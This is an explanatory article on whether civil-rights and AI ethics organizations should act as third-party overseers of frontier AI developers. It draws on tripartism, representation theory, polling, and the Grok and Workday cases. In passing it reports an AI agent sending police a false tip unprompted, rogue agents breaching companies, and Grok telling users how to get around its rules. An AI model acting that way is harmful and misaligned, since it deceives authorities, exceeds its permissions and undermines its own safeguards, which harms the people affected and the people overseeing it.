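# Civil-rights and AI ethics organizations as overseers of frontier AI developers

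## Frontier developers, outside overseers and the groups in question

Civil-rights organizations and AI ethics institutes are private, mostly nonprofit groups that study and fight discrimination, surveillance and other harms caused by technology. In the United States, they have worked for years on software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or matches faces for the police. Many now ask for a role in overseeing the companies that build the most capable AI models, and they justify the request by pointing to the people they represent.

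In May 2024, thirteen groups, including the AI Now Institute, a research organization, and Color Of Change, a racial-justice group, published *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* in reply to a Senate plan for AI legislation. Senators had prepared the plan through nine closed "Insight Forums," where 41% of the participants had ties to the tech industry. The groups argued that company representatives will always put their bottom line first, while civil-society representatives know what it is like to live with AI's harms. They called this knowledge "crucial expertise" and wanted lawmakers to give "meaningful power" to the people who have it. But they were writing about AI law of every sort, from immigration to climate, so it takes further argument to show that they should help supervise a few frontier developers.

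A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training such a model, as the law firm Nelson Mullins explains in *California SB 53*.

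Present harms are harms that AI systems already in use do to identifiable people. For example, Miranda Bogen, then a policy analyst at the civil-rights and technology nonprofit Upturn, co-wrote research showing that Facebook's system for delivering advertisements could lead to biased outcomes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A person who never sees a job advertisement because of such a system has lost a chance to learn about the job, though she may never find out.

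Catastrophic-capability risks are risks of mass harm from what a model can do. The usual example is a model with enough knowledge of biology to help a small group make and release a pathogen. California's legislators defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the copy of the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

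Present and catastrophic harms call for different evidence. Present harms have victims, whom an investigator can find and count. Most catastrophic harms have not happened, so an overseer has to test a model for the dangerous ability beforehand. Some events don't fit neatly into either category. In 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps without human prompting, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This was minor compared with a pandemic, but people who study loss of control worry about this kind of unsupervised action.

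As of early December 2026, developers still do much of the testing of frontier models in-house. OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, which combines automated tests with expert review, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own internal programs, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. California now requires developers to publish such frameworks and transparency reports, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Federal testing before release is voluntary. The White House finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, weeks after rogue agents had breached several companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In September, six companies signed a voluntary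 White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The federal office that does the testing is very small. It is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press reported all this in November, in a story La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials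 also told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

A third-party overseer is a body other than the company or the state that has a recognized role in checking the company. Commercial and nonprofit evaluation firms already do some of this work for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies can limit the firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what purpose government testing serves if companies are also to build their own evaluation systems and hire their own evaluators. Civil-rights groups would be a different kind of overseer because the developer would not be their client.

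### Tripartism

Scholars of regulation use the term "tripartism" for an arrangement in which a private group works beside the regulator and the firm. Its main statement is a chapter by Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) in *Responsive Regulation*, a book about how governments can police business without relying wholly on either punishment or trust.

Ayres and Braithwaite start by treating regulation as a game between an agency and a firm, using an example from the political scientist John Scholz. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the agency can be flexible or punish every technical breach. If both cooperate, the firm finds a clever way to remove 100 tons of sulfur from the air each year, at a cost of only $2 million. But in a single encounter, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Repeated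 encounters can sustain cooperation, because each side can punish the other's defection next time.

Repeated contact also encourages capture, in which a firm wins its regulator over, and sometimes corruption. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies, when those companies belonged to one industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from the industry. This pattern could reflect healthy cooperation or capture, and the data are not enough to tell which. Frontier AI closely fits the first two conditions because it has only a handful of developers, all in one industry. Traditional remedies, such as rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion with narrow rules, reduce capture but also undermine cooperation.

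Ayres and Braithwaite's way out is to bring in a third player. Under tripartism a public-interest group gets three powers:

1. The group and all its members can see all the information that the regulator has.
2. The group has a seat at the table when the agency and the firm negotiate.
3. The group can sue or prosecute under the regulatory statute on the same footing as the regulator.

The group can use these to go after a firm directly. It can also put pressure on a regulator who fails to do so, and the authors think this pressure does much to keep regulators honest. Braithwaite is blunter in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, where he writes that unless there is a third party in the game, money will capture and corrupt the regulator.

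Their simplest illustration is workplace safety. The workers elect a union safety representative, who walks the site with the government inspector, as the company's safety officer does. She attends the closing meeting, can ask questions, and receives the inspection report and the letters that follow it. If the inspector should have shut down a dangerous machine and did not, she can pursue the shutdown herself. When the book appeared, most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws roughly along these lines.

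Ayres and Braithwaite would have the state, or a council of public-interest groups, give the seat in each field to the group best able to fight for the purpose of the particular statute. They refuse to define the public interest in advance, and they accept that the chosen group will often have interests of its own. Car-rental firms might be the right choice for a law on the quality of automobiles, and flour millers for one on the price of wheat. To keep the chosen group from becoming lenient in its turn, they want rival groups to be able to compete for the seat and rivals inside the group to be able to unseat its negotiators. On this theory, a civil-rights group would not earn the seat just by having a record of speaking for injured people. It would have to be the best available fighter for the law at issue, and it is far from obvious that it would be for a statute on biological weapons.

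Ayres and Braithwaite concede some of the theory's weak points. In *Tripartism* (1991), the article behind the chapter, they call their case "purely theoretical" and ask others to find out where it holds. They also say that tripartism fails where the weaker party has neither a power base nor an information base, so the state may have to pay for the group's technical experts. A critic argued in *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals would probably not make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

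Tripartism faces a more basic difficulty with frontier AI, because Ayres and Braithwaite designed it for carrying out laws that a legislature has already settled. California has such a law, but Congress had none for frontier safety in September 2026, when a coalition including Common Cause and Public Citizen was still asking the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but what they would do about AI was still unclear at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

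### Five kinds of group

The organizations that might take such a seat differ considerably, and their differences affect which of the three powers they could use.

Membership organizations are made up of individual members. The NAACP, founded in 1909 to defend the rights of Black Americans, is the best known. Its members join local branches, and the organization lobbies, registers voters and brings lawsuits. The League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC) has a similar structure.

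The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of more than 240 national organizations, according to its *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias*. Since September 2023 it has run a Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which does research, advocacy and training on AI and privacy; voting and online platforms; and broadband access. The center's essay collection *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) gives a fair idea of its interests, covering hiring software, disability, the siting of data centers, immigration surveillance, Latino civil rights, state law and elections. The center also commissions polls. In its May 2026 online survey of 1,000 adults, 75% said that companies using AI for decisions on jobs, loans and housing should have to prove that their systems do not discriminate. The survey is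 thin evidence of a public mandate to oversee developers, because an advocacy group paid for it and the question concerned companies that use AI.

Litigators work mainly through the courts. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law brings discrimination cases and drafts model legislation. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) does much the same for a wider range of liberties, and companies fear its lawsuits rather than its large membership. Of the five kinds of group, litigators have the most experience with anything like Ayres and Braithwaite's third power.

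Unlike the NAACP, the research institutes have scholars rather than members. AI Now writes about the market power of large technology companies. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google, does research with communities that the industry tends to overlook. Data & Society studies the social effects of automated systems, and the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, combines research on biased face analysis with public campaigning. These groups can make good use of information, but it is less clear whom they represent.

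Technology-policy groups work on the details of law and engineering. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) in Washington has an AI Governance Lab, whose founding director, Miranda Bogen, studied Facebook's advertisements and then led responsible-AI strategy at Meta before joining CDT. Ayres and Braithwaite would recognize this career path. Someone who has worked inside the industry knows where to look for problems, but that same familiarity with the industry worries regulators.

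These categories are rough, and groups from different categories often campaign together. LULAC, the Lawyers' Committee, Data & Society and CDT signed a 2026 letter in which the Leadership Conference asked for mandatory bias testing and strong enforcement in federal AI law. Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed it, though its own September letter was about catastrophic risk. Reliable public figures for the groups' budgets and staff are harder to find than their membership claims, which matters because oversight would require paid technical experts.

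### What the groups have now

None of these groups holds the three powers over a frontier developer at the federal level. They lack information even about the rules for testing AI models. The White House had still not published its August testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right wrote to ask for it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

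The Trump administration announced that it planned to test frontier models before their release, and press reports described a working group that would consider how. Data & Society responded in May 2026 with *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*. The institute agreed that government oversight was long overdue but objected that the proposed group reportedly included only government and industry representatives. It warned that such a group could become a formal partnership with the companies under evaluation, and said that it left out independent researchers, civil-society organizations, labor, consumer advocates, state regulators and the communities that AI systems affect.

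Data & Society also objected that a laboratory test of a few "frontier" models is only one point in a long chain, and noted that the government's own testing center had recently called monitoring after deployment a crucial practice. Its complaint about membership rested on early reports of a plan, as the institute acknowledged. The complaint was also more modest than tripartism, because Data & Society asked why outsiders were missing without saying which of them should be included or what they should be able to do.

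Enforcement is the furthest off, since a voluntary accord creates no legal duty that anyone could enforce. Bogen made a related point in September, saying that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." A civil-rights group that had the test results but no right to act on them would be in the same position.

Civil-rights and AI ethics organizations could be useful overseers because they know people whom deployed AI has hurt, and they have reason to keep pressing once a regulator and a handful of companies have grown comfortable with each other. But the people they speak for may never have chosen them, and skill at finding discrimination may be of little use in judging whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

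## What it takes to represent people harmed by AI

*Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, written by thirteen groups, argues that civil society should have more than a chance to testify or a seat at the table. Its reasoning is that AI does the most damage to historically oppressed communities, which also have less political power to make the government address the harm.

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

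1. AI systems already harm some communities more than others.
2. The groups know what those communities need.
3. Those communities accept the groups as speaking for them.
4. Therefore the groups may speak for those communities and should have power on their behalf.

The groups put most of their effort into showing the harm, collecting 206 links. They based their claim to knowledge on the "lived experience" of people already harmed by AI. But they took the communities' acceptance of their representatives for granted. When they called for giving power to "those representing impacted communities", they assumed that the communities have representatives and that everyone knows who they are.

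Acceptance by the people they represent matters for civil-rights and AI ethics groups because the groups want power as well as a hearing. A doctor may know what is best for her patients, but she can't consent to treatment for them. Similarly, a group's expertise is a good reason to listen to it but doesn't entitle it to make decisions on other people's behalf.

### What representation means

Theorists still usually start with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes several senses of the word, four of which matter here. Authorization means that people gave the representative the right to act for them, as voters do in an election. Accountability means that they can make the representative answer for her actions, as voters do at the next election. Likeness, which Pitkin called descriptive representation, means that the representative resembles them, perhaps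 in race, sex or experience. Acting for means that the representative does what serves them. Pitkin considered this last sense central and defined it as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them." A representative therefore has to both serve people's interests and respond to their wishes, which is hard when they want something other than what would serve them best.

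In *The Representative Claim* (2006), the political theorist Michael Saward objected that Pitkin treated the represented as a group whose interests were already known. In his view, representatives partly create the group they speak for by describing it, so he studied the claim to represent. In such a claim, someone (the maker) presents a person or organization (the subject) as standing for a certain picture of a group (the object). The picture relates in some way to the real people (the referent), and the maker offers the claim to an audience.

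A statement by eight civil-rights leaders, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published in reply to an executive order against state AI laws, includes an example of a claim to represent others. Marc Morial, president of the National Urban League, wrote that the communities his organization serves have no reason to expect protection from Silicon Valley's "power players," who routinely "exclude us" from the tech economy. Morial is the maker of the claim, and the National Urban League is its subject, the proposed representative. The object is those communities as Morial portrays them, shut out by tech companies and distrustful of them. The referent is everyone who actually lives there, including people who work in tech or like using AI. The audience is the state leaders whom Morial wanted to keep their power to regulate. By moving from "the communities we serve" to "us"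 within a sentence, he claimed to belong to those communities as well as to serve them.

Saward's main point is that the people described can always answer back, which he calls "reading back", as in "who are you to tell me what I want?" His British example is Michael Howard, the Conservative leader, who portrayed voters in 2005 as deeply worried about immigration, a claim the election result did not support. The election tested Howard's claim in one night, while a nonprofit organization can operate for decades without a comparable test. A claim can also silence people, because an official who has heard from their spokesman may see no need to hear from them. In a later essay for openDemocracy, Saward recommended a "healthy scepticism" toward all such claims and, above all, asking what the people in question think of them.

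This account explains how claims work but not which ones deserve to succeed. Laura Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* takes seriously the question in its title, which *The Economist* asked in 2000 when it complained that activist groups were "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative." Nobody elected Martin Luther King Jr. to speak for Black Americans, yet it would be odd to say that he did not represent them. Montanaro calls people like King self-appointed representatives. She judges them by comparing the people they say they speak for, their claimed constituency, with the people who can approve of them and demand an account, their authorizing constituency. The singer Bono claimed to speak for poor and sick Africans, but his authorizing constituency was the seven million members of ONE, the organization he co-founded. If few of those members are among the Africans he speaks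 for, the relationship starts to look paternalistic.

Montanaro does not think a mismatch necessarily disqualifies a representative. Bono may still have done Africans some good, and she thinks results count too, though they call for extra caution where the people concerned had no say. She also thinks self-appointed representatives are needed because elections leave some people with hardly any voice, and an outside group can make officials notice them. But she warns that an organization can become more loyal to its funders, and she notes that the European Commission includes such organizations in its decisions without asking them to prove whom they represent. An American regulator would make the same mistake by giving a seat to the best-known civil-rights group without asking for that proof.

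### How the five kinds of group do on these tests

Membership organizations come closest to passing this test. People choose to join the NAACP, and members have a say in who leads it. But the NAACP speaks for Black Americans generally, most of whom have never joined. Montanaro makes the same point about the National Organization for Women, which seeks equality for all women, not only its members. Still, the NAACP's members overlap with the people it speaks for much more than in Bono's case, since a Black person who disagrees with the NAACP can join it and argue. Al Sharpton made a similar appeal to membership in the civil-rights leaders' statement, where he mentioned that his National Action Network has more than 140 chapters.

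A coalition is a step further removed from the people it represents than its member organizations are. The Leadership Conference says its members charge it with protecting the rights of "all persons in the United States." It therefore claims to represent the whole country, and it gets its authority from some 240 organizations. Those organizations can leave or complain, but a person turned down by a tenant-screening program has no direct way to do either.

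Litigators have explicit authorization from their few clients, but a civil-rights case usually aims to change conditions for thousands of others who never hired them. President Kennedy asked private lawyers to form the Lawyers' Committee in 1963, before it had any clients. Courts impose a small part of Montanaro's test on an organization that sues on behalf of its members, because it has to identify a member with an injury.

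The research institutes fail on authorization because they have no members or clients, but some do well on likeness. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League started her research after face-detection software failed to find her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She had experienced the harm herself, though no one had chosen her to speak about it. Montanaro argues that communities may care less about likeness than about whether a representative talks to them and gets results. If so, an institute like DAIR, which does its research with the communities concerned, may have a better claim to represent people than one whose staff resemble the people they write about.

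Technology-policy groups such as CDT mostly offer expertise, and they can argue for a seat without claiming to represent anyone. Other groups sometimes do the same. *U.S. lawmakers should govern AI to help people*, by the digital-rights organization Access Now, endorsed the shadow report partly for putting people's digital rights above the industry's interests. Anyone may defend a right without the permission of those who hold it. But a group that argues this way has to win on the merits like any other expert, without the special standing that comes from speaking for injured people.

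| Kind of group | Who authorizes it | Whom it answers to | Likeness to people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership organizations | Their members, a small part of those they speak for | Members | Strong |
| Coalition | Its member organizations | Member organizations | Through some of its members |
| Litigators | Named clients | Clients and donors | Varies |
| Research institutes | Nobody outside the institute | Boards and funders | Strong among some founders |
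| Technology-policy groups | Nobody outside the group | Boards and funders | Weak |

Many national advocacy organizations have the mismatch that worries Montanaro. The members of those described in Nonprofit Quarterly were mostly educated professionals who gave money, while the people whose interests the organizations championed were mostly poor people, people of color and children. Four in five of these organizations did not survey their members or constituents. They might have acted for their constituents anyway, but the only way to find out is to look at what such organizations do.

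### Advocates who miss part of their constituency

The political scientist Dara Strolovitch looked at this closely in 2000, for a book called *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007). She surveyed 286 national organizations that spoke for women, people of color and low-income people, and interviewed officers at forty of them. As Strolovitch, in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, explains, she asked each organization how active it was on four issues, on a scale from 1 to 5. She chose the issues by whom they affected. For women's organizations they were:

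- Social Security, which affects nearly everyone;
- violence against women, which any woman may suffer;
- affirmative action in higher education, which matters mostly to women with a college education;
- welfare reform, which matters mostly to poor women.

Most organizations were significantly less active on the issue affecting their worst-off constituents than on the one affecting their better-off constituents, even when the neglected issue affected more people. The gap remained after Strolovitch controlled for other possible explanations. Economic justice groups followed the same pattern. Only eight of the 66 in the study did anything about public funding for reproductive health services, which poor women depend on. The 66 groups' average activity on the issue was 1.16, barely above the bottom of the scale and the lowest of any kind of organization on any issue in the study.

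Strolovitch's interviews suggest why. One director said that his organization focused on economic questions, although paying for an abortion is also an economic question. Another said that on this issue his organization just signed on to "other people's stuff." Officers often assumed that some other group would handle the issue, or that gains for better-off constituents would trickle down. Organizations were somewhat more likely to work on these issues in coalitions, but they put less effort into those coalitions than into their others. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, Strolovitch wrote that groups seldom used the courts but were substantially more likely to do so for their advantaged subgroups.

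The same pattern is plausible with AI. Software that ranks résumés for office jobs affects people with degrees, and software that sets a disabled person's hours of home care affects people on Medicaid. Strolovitch's evidence suggests that the job applicants would get more of the lawyers' time. The shadow report does list low-income people, disabled people and people who mainly speak a language other than English among those Congress should protect. But Strolovitch measured activity, and adding a line to a joint report takes a coalition very little effort.

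Her survey is limited evidence about groups today because it is a quarter of a century old and officers rated their own organizations. She observes that advocates now talk much more about people who face several disadvantages at once. But a second survey in 2007 suggested that the gap over reproductive health funding had grown, and organizations of every type reported more difficulty pursuing issues that affected their worst-off constituents.

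Strolovitch found that the bias was neither intentional nor universal. Some groups correct for it with rules that push neglected issues up the agenda, close ties to state and local groups, and boards that include people from the worst-off parts of the constituency. A regulator choosing an overseer could reasonably ask whether it has these practices.

It also matters who would be represented without civil-rights groups. Strolovitch cites data on nearly 12,000 organizations with representatives in Washington. More than a third represented corporations, while labor unions and groups for women, people of color, LGBT people and the poor each made up about 4 percent or less. Even a civil-rights group that attends mainly to its middle-class members represents people whom a frontier developer's lobbyists do not.

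### Derrick Bell and the school cases

Derrick Bell, a law professor who had supervised school-desegregation cases for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund in the 1960s, described a sharper conflict in *Serving Two Masters* (1976). He argued that by the 1970s the lawyers in such cases were still pressing for racially balanced schools, often by busing, while many of the Black parents they represented cared more about better teaching. In Boston, a coalition of Black community groups wanted to put better education first, but the plaintiffs' lawyers held to racial balance. In Atlanta, the local NAACP branch accepted a 1973 settlement that limited busing and gave Black administrators more of the top jobs in the school system, and the national NAACP suspended the branch's leaders.

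The two masters of Bell's title were the clients and the donors who paid for the litigation. The donors, mostly middle-class and both Black and white, believed in integration, as did the lawyers. The cases were class actions, so a few named families stood for every Black child in a district, and most parents had no dealings with the lawyers who spoke for them. In Montanaro's terms, the parents were the claimed constituency and the donors did much of the authorizing.

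Bell's critics had good replies. The Constitution forbade segregated schools, and a majority of parents could not vote away the rights of a child who wanted to attend an integrated one. The class also included children too young to have an opinion, who would have to live with any compromise. Another reply is that it was hard to know what the clients really wanted. Deborah Rhode's *Class Conflicts in Class Actions* (1982) examined this problem in large classes. Members may disagree or may never have considered the choices before them, so a lawyer who asks everyone may still not get a usable answer.

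Evidence for a third reply came much later. In *Long-Run Impacts of School Desegregation and School Quality on Adult Attainments* (2011), the economist Rucker Johnson followed children into adulthood and compared those whose districts had come under court-ordered desegregation with those whose districts had not yet done so. Black children who attended desegregated schools got more education, earned more and were less likely to go to prison, and white children did no worse. The lawyers may therefore have served the interests of families whose wishes they overrode. But Johnson attributed much of the gain to higher spending per pupil and smaller classes, which is close to what Bell's dissenting parents had asked for.

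The lawyers seem to have met only one half of Pitkin's definition. Bell showed that they were not responsive to the people they represented, though Johnson's findings suggest that they were right about those people's interests. A group overseeing a frontier developer could also be unresponsive if, for example, its funders cared most about bias in hiring software while the people it spoke for cared most about losing their jobs to AI. It would be rash for the group to count on being right about those people's interests.

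### Whether the people represented share the agenda

A group can find out what its constituents think by asking them. The Leadership Conference did some of this in its May 2026 poll, in which three-quarters of adults wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The pollster, Jonathan Voss, reports in *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (2026) that he drew 1,000 adults from a volunteer online panel. He added 100 respondents from each of four groups (Black, Latino, Asian American and Indigenous) so that each would be large enough to examine, then weighted the results to match the makeup of the country. The full sample included 252 Black, 262 Latino, 168 Asian American and 134 Indigenous respondents.

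For samples of this size, the margin of error is about 6 points for Black and Latino respondents, 7.5 for Asian Americans and 8.5 for Indigenous people. Voss's memo also mentions split-sampling, which means putting a question to only part of the sample, and this would widen the margins to between 9 and 12 points if he halved the groups. These figures assume a random sample, which a volunteer panel is not, so they are only a rough guide. The results by race, which the Leadership Conference published alongside the memo, were as follows:

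| Respondents | Favor requiring proof of no discrimination | Strongly favor it | Favor bias testing before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 81% | 62% | 69% |
| Latino | 69% | 55% | 69% |
| Asian American | 63% | 39% | 59% |
| Indigenous | 76% | 51% | 57% |
| White | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| All | 75% | 53% | 66% |

Support for the proof requirement was only 6 points higher among Black respondents than among white respondents, which could be chance, but strong support was 12 points higher, which is probably a real difference. This is some evidence that Black Americans feel more strongly about this part of the agenda, and the NAACP or the Leadership Conference could fairly cite it. Asian Americans, by contrast, were the least enthusiastic about the requirement. Among Democrats, 63% strongly favored it, compared with 43% of Republicans.

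The Leadership Conference stresses that support for the proof requirement is broad, and 72% of Republicans favored it. Support was higher among respondents who expected AI to help them (81%) than among those who expected it to harm them (73%). These results are good evidence that the policy is popular, but they lend less support to the claim to represent people harmed by AI, because a policy that most of the country supports does not need a special representative for those people.

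The poll also covered only proposals about discrimination. Respondents did not have to say how much bias matters to them compared with other problems they might want an overseer to work on, such as chatbots that harm children, electricity bills or AI that helps people make biological weapons. And someone can favor a rule against biased hiring software without wanting a particular organization to negotiate with OpenAI for them.

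Other polls do little to fill the gap. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. But a person can distrust a chatbot's answers without worrying about either discrimination or catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy organization, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and broke down their answers by race in *AI Crosstabs* (2026), but the sample included only 185 Black voters, 55 Hispanic voters and 65 voters grouped as "Asian / Other." The margin of error for 55 people is about 13 points, so a 10-point difference between Hispanic and white voters in worry about some AI risk could easily be chance.

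These polls therefore don't show whether Black or Latino Americans worry more about biased AI than about catastrophic AI. To find out, a pollster would have to make each respondent choose which worries them more, with perhaps 1,000 respondents in each group to bring the margin of error down to 3 points. Adding a question about which organizations, if any, respondents would trust to speak for them would cost little more.

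Even a poll like that would sort people by race rather than by whether AI had harmed them. Many people harmed by AI don't know it, since a rejected job applicant seldom learns that software rejected her. Until someone tells her, she can't accept or refuse a representative for people harmed in this way. Saward expects those who claim to represent others to create the audience for their claims, and a group that finds such people, tells them what happened and asks what they want done about it has a better claim to represent them.

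## Which harms of deployed AI lead back to a frontier developer

Even a group with a good claim to represent people harmed by AI needs a further reason to oversee a frontier developer, because another company may have built the software that harmed them. The best-known cases of discrimination mostly involve automated decision systems, which use past data to make one kind of prediction, such as whether a tenant will pay the rent. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, lists six examples of discrimination by such systems, none of which was a frontier model: a Pennsylvania county's program for choosing which families to investigate, a system that predicted exam grades, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, software that scored patients, tenant-screening scores, and COMPAS, which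 predicts whether offenders will commit another crime.

A 2019 study found that patient-scoring software gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The software used predicted cost as a measure of illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients in the past. The software's makers could correct this by having it predict illness instead, but OpenAI could do nothing about it.

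A frontier developer can cause harm through systems other than its frontier models. Meta is a frontier developer, for example, but the Facebook advertising system that Miranda Bogen helped to study was not a general-purpose model. A group that has spent years fighting tenant-screening companies has good evidence that AI can discriminate, but it still has to explain why it should have a say over Anthropic.

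A frontier developer can harm people through its own product, through another company's service built on its model, or through its infrastructure. The person who can fix the problem differs in each case, and so does the evidence that a group would need:

| Route | Who controls the cause | Who can fix it | What a group would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own product | The developer, and users who misuse the product | The developer | Safeguards, test results, complaints, counts of harmful outputs |
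| Another company's service | The developer, the company that built the service and the customer, each in part | The service's builder or customer for its own users; the developer for everyone | Bias tests, customers' settings, results for each group of people |
| Infrastructure | Whoever runs the data center and its power supply | The operator, or the agency that issues permits | Permits, fuel records, air measurements |

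### The developer's own product: Grok's abusive images

In December 2025, xAI gave all users of its chatbot Grok tools to generate and edit images, and many used them to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images on the social platform X between December 29 and January 8. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* (2026). Both figures are estimates, not counts of illegal images.

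In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the sexualized images made with Grok. Relying on consumer-protection law, they sued X, SpaceX and Grok's developer, xAI, which SpaceX had bought in February and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. Virginia argues that the images resulted from xAI's own design decisions. It alleges that most major developers built their products so that they could not make sexualized images, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, an Associated Press story republished by HeadTopics. xAI instead promoted a "spicy mode", and its published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model, told Grok to "assume good intent". After a global backlash in January, the company limited the image tools to paying users, which Virginia says "simply made that generation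 profitable".

The company blames "bad actors" and says that it acted promptly to tighten its protections. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make sexual images of children, its first case against a user (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The company is partly right, since users asked for the images and some of them committed serious crimes, but only the company could change what Grok would produce for the next user. After its early attempts to do so, Reuters found in February that Grok still produced sexualized images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*). Virginia's investigators also reported that Grok sometimes gave users instructions for getting around its rules. No court has yet ruled on the two states' claims.

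The Center for Countering Digital Hate could make its estimate because Grok had posted the images publicly on X. Virginia alleges that people could also make them through Grok's separate app and website, where outsiders have no similar way to count them. A group with access to the company could ask it for those counts, its safety test results, and its reasons for releasing the tools when it did. The group could not simply inspect the images, because possessing sexual images of children is a crime.

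### Another company's service: hiring tools and *Mobley v. Workday*

Lawyers distinguish between the developer of an AI system, who builds it, and the deployer, who uses it on people. xAI was both the developer and the deployer of Grok. Hiring may involve three companies. A frontier developer trains a general model, a vendor uses it to build a tool that ranks résumés, and an employer uses the tool to sort applicants. If the tool unfairly rejects disabled people, the fault could lie in the model, the vendor's instructions or the employer's settings.

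*Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case, is about the last two. Derek Mobley says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used hiring software from Workday, which is not a frontier developer. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

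Workday replied that it only supplied a tool. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, as the law firm Seyfarth explained in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Mobley had alleged that employers gave Workday the job of rejecting candidates. Lin contrasted this with spreadsheets and email programs, which employers use in hiring without giving them that job. She also imagined a vendor whose software secretly rejected graduates of historically Black colleges. If vendors could not be agents, she reasoned, nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination, because the employers would not have known about it.

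In the same decision, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern unequal results and require no proof of intent. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026), Workday could be directly liable under that law for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

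The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In September, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of a class that could include millions of applicants. Their experts calculated that rejections of Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from the expected number, and those of women more than 15, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026). Gaps like these are almost impossible to explain by chance, but with millions of applications, even a small difference in rejection rates can produce a high figure.

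Workday answered on November 10 that it was "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as Bot Mutiny reported in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It said customers decide whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. It also said the plaintiffs described the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched a feature on and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, a rejection from an employer that uses Workday is weak evidence that AI was responsible. The plaintiffs argue that the design is the same for all the employers, so the court can judge it once for everybody.

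Workday has also asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. She provisionally allowed the group to proceed together in May 2025, and will hear both disputes on March 9, 2027.

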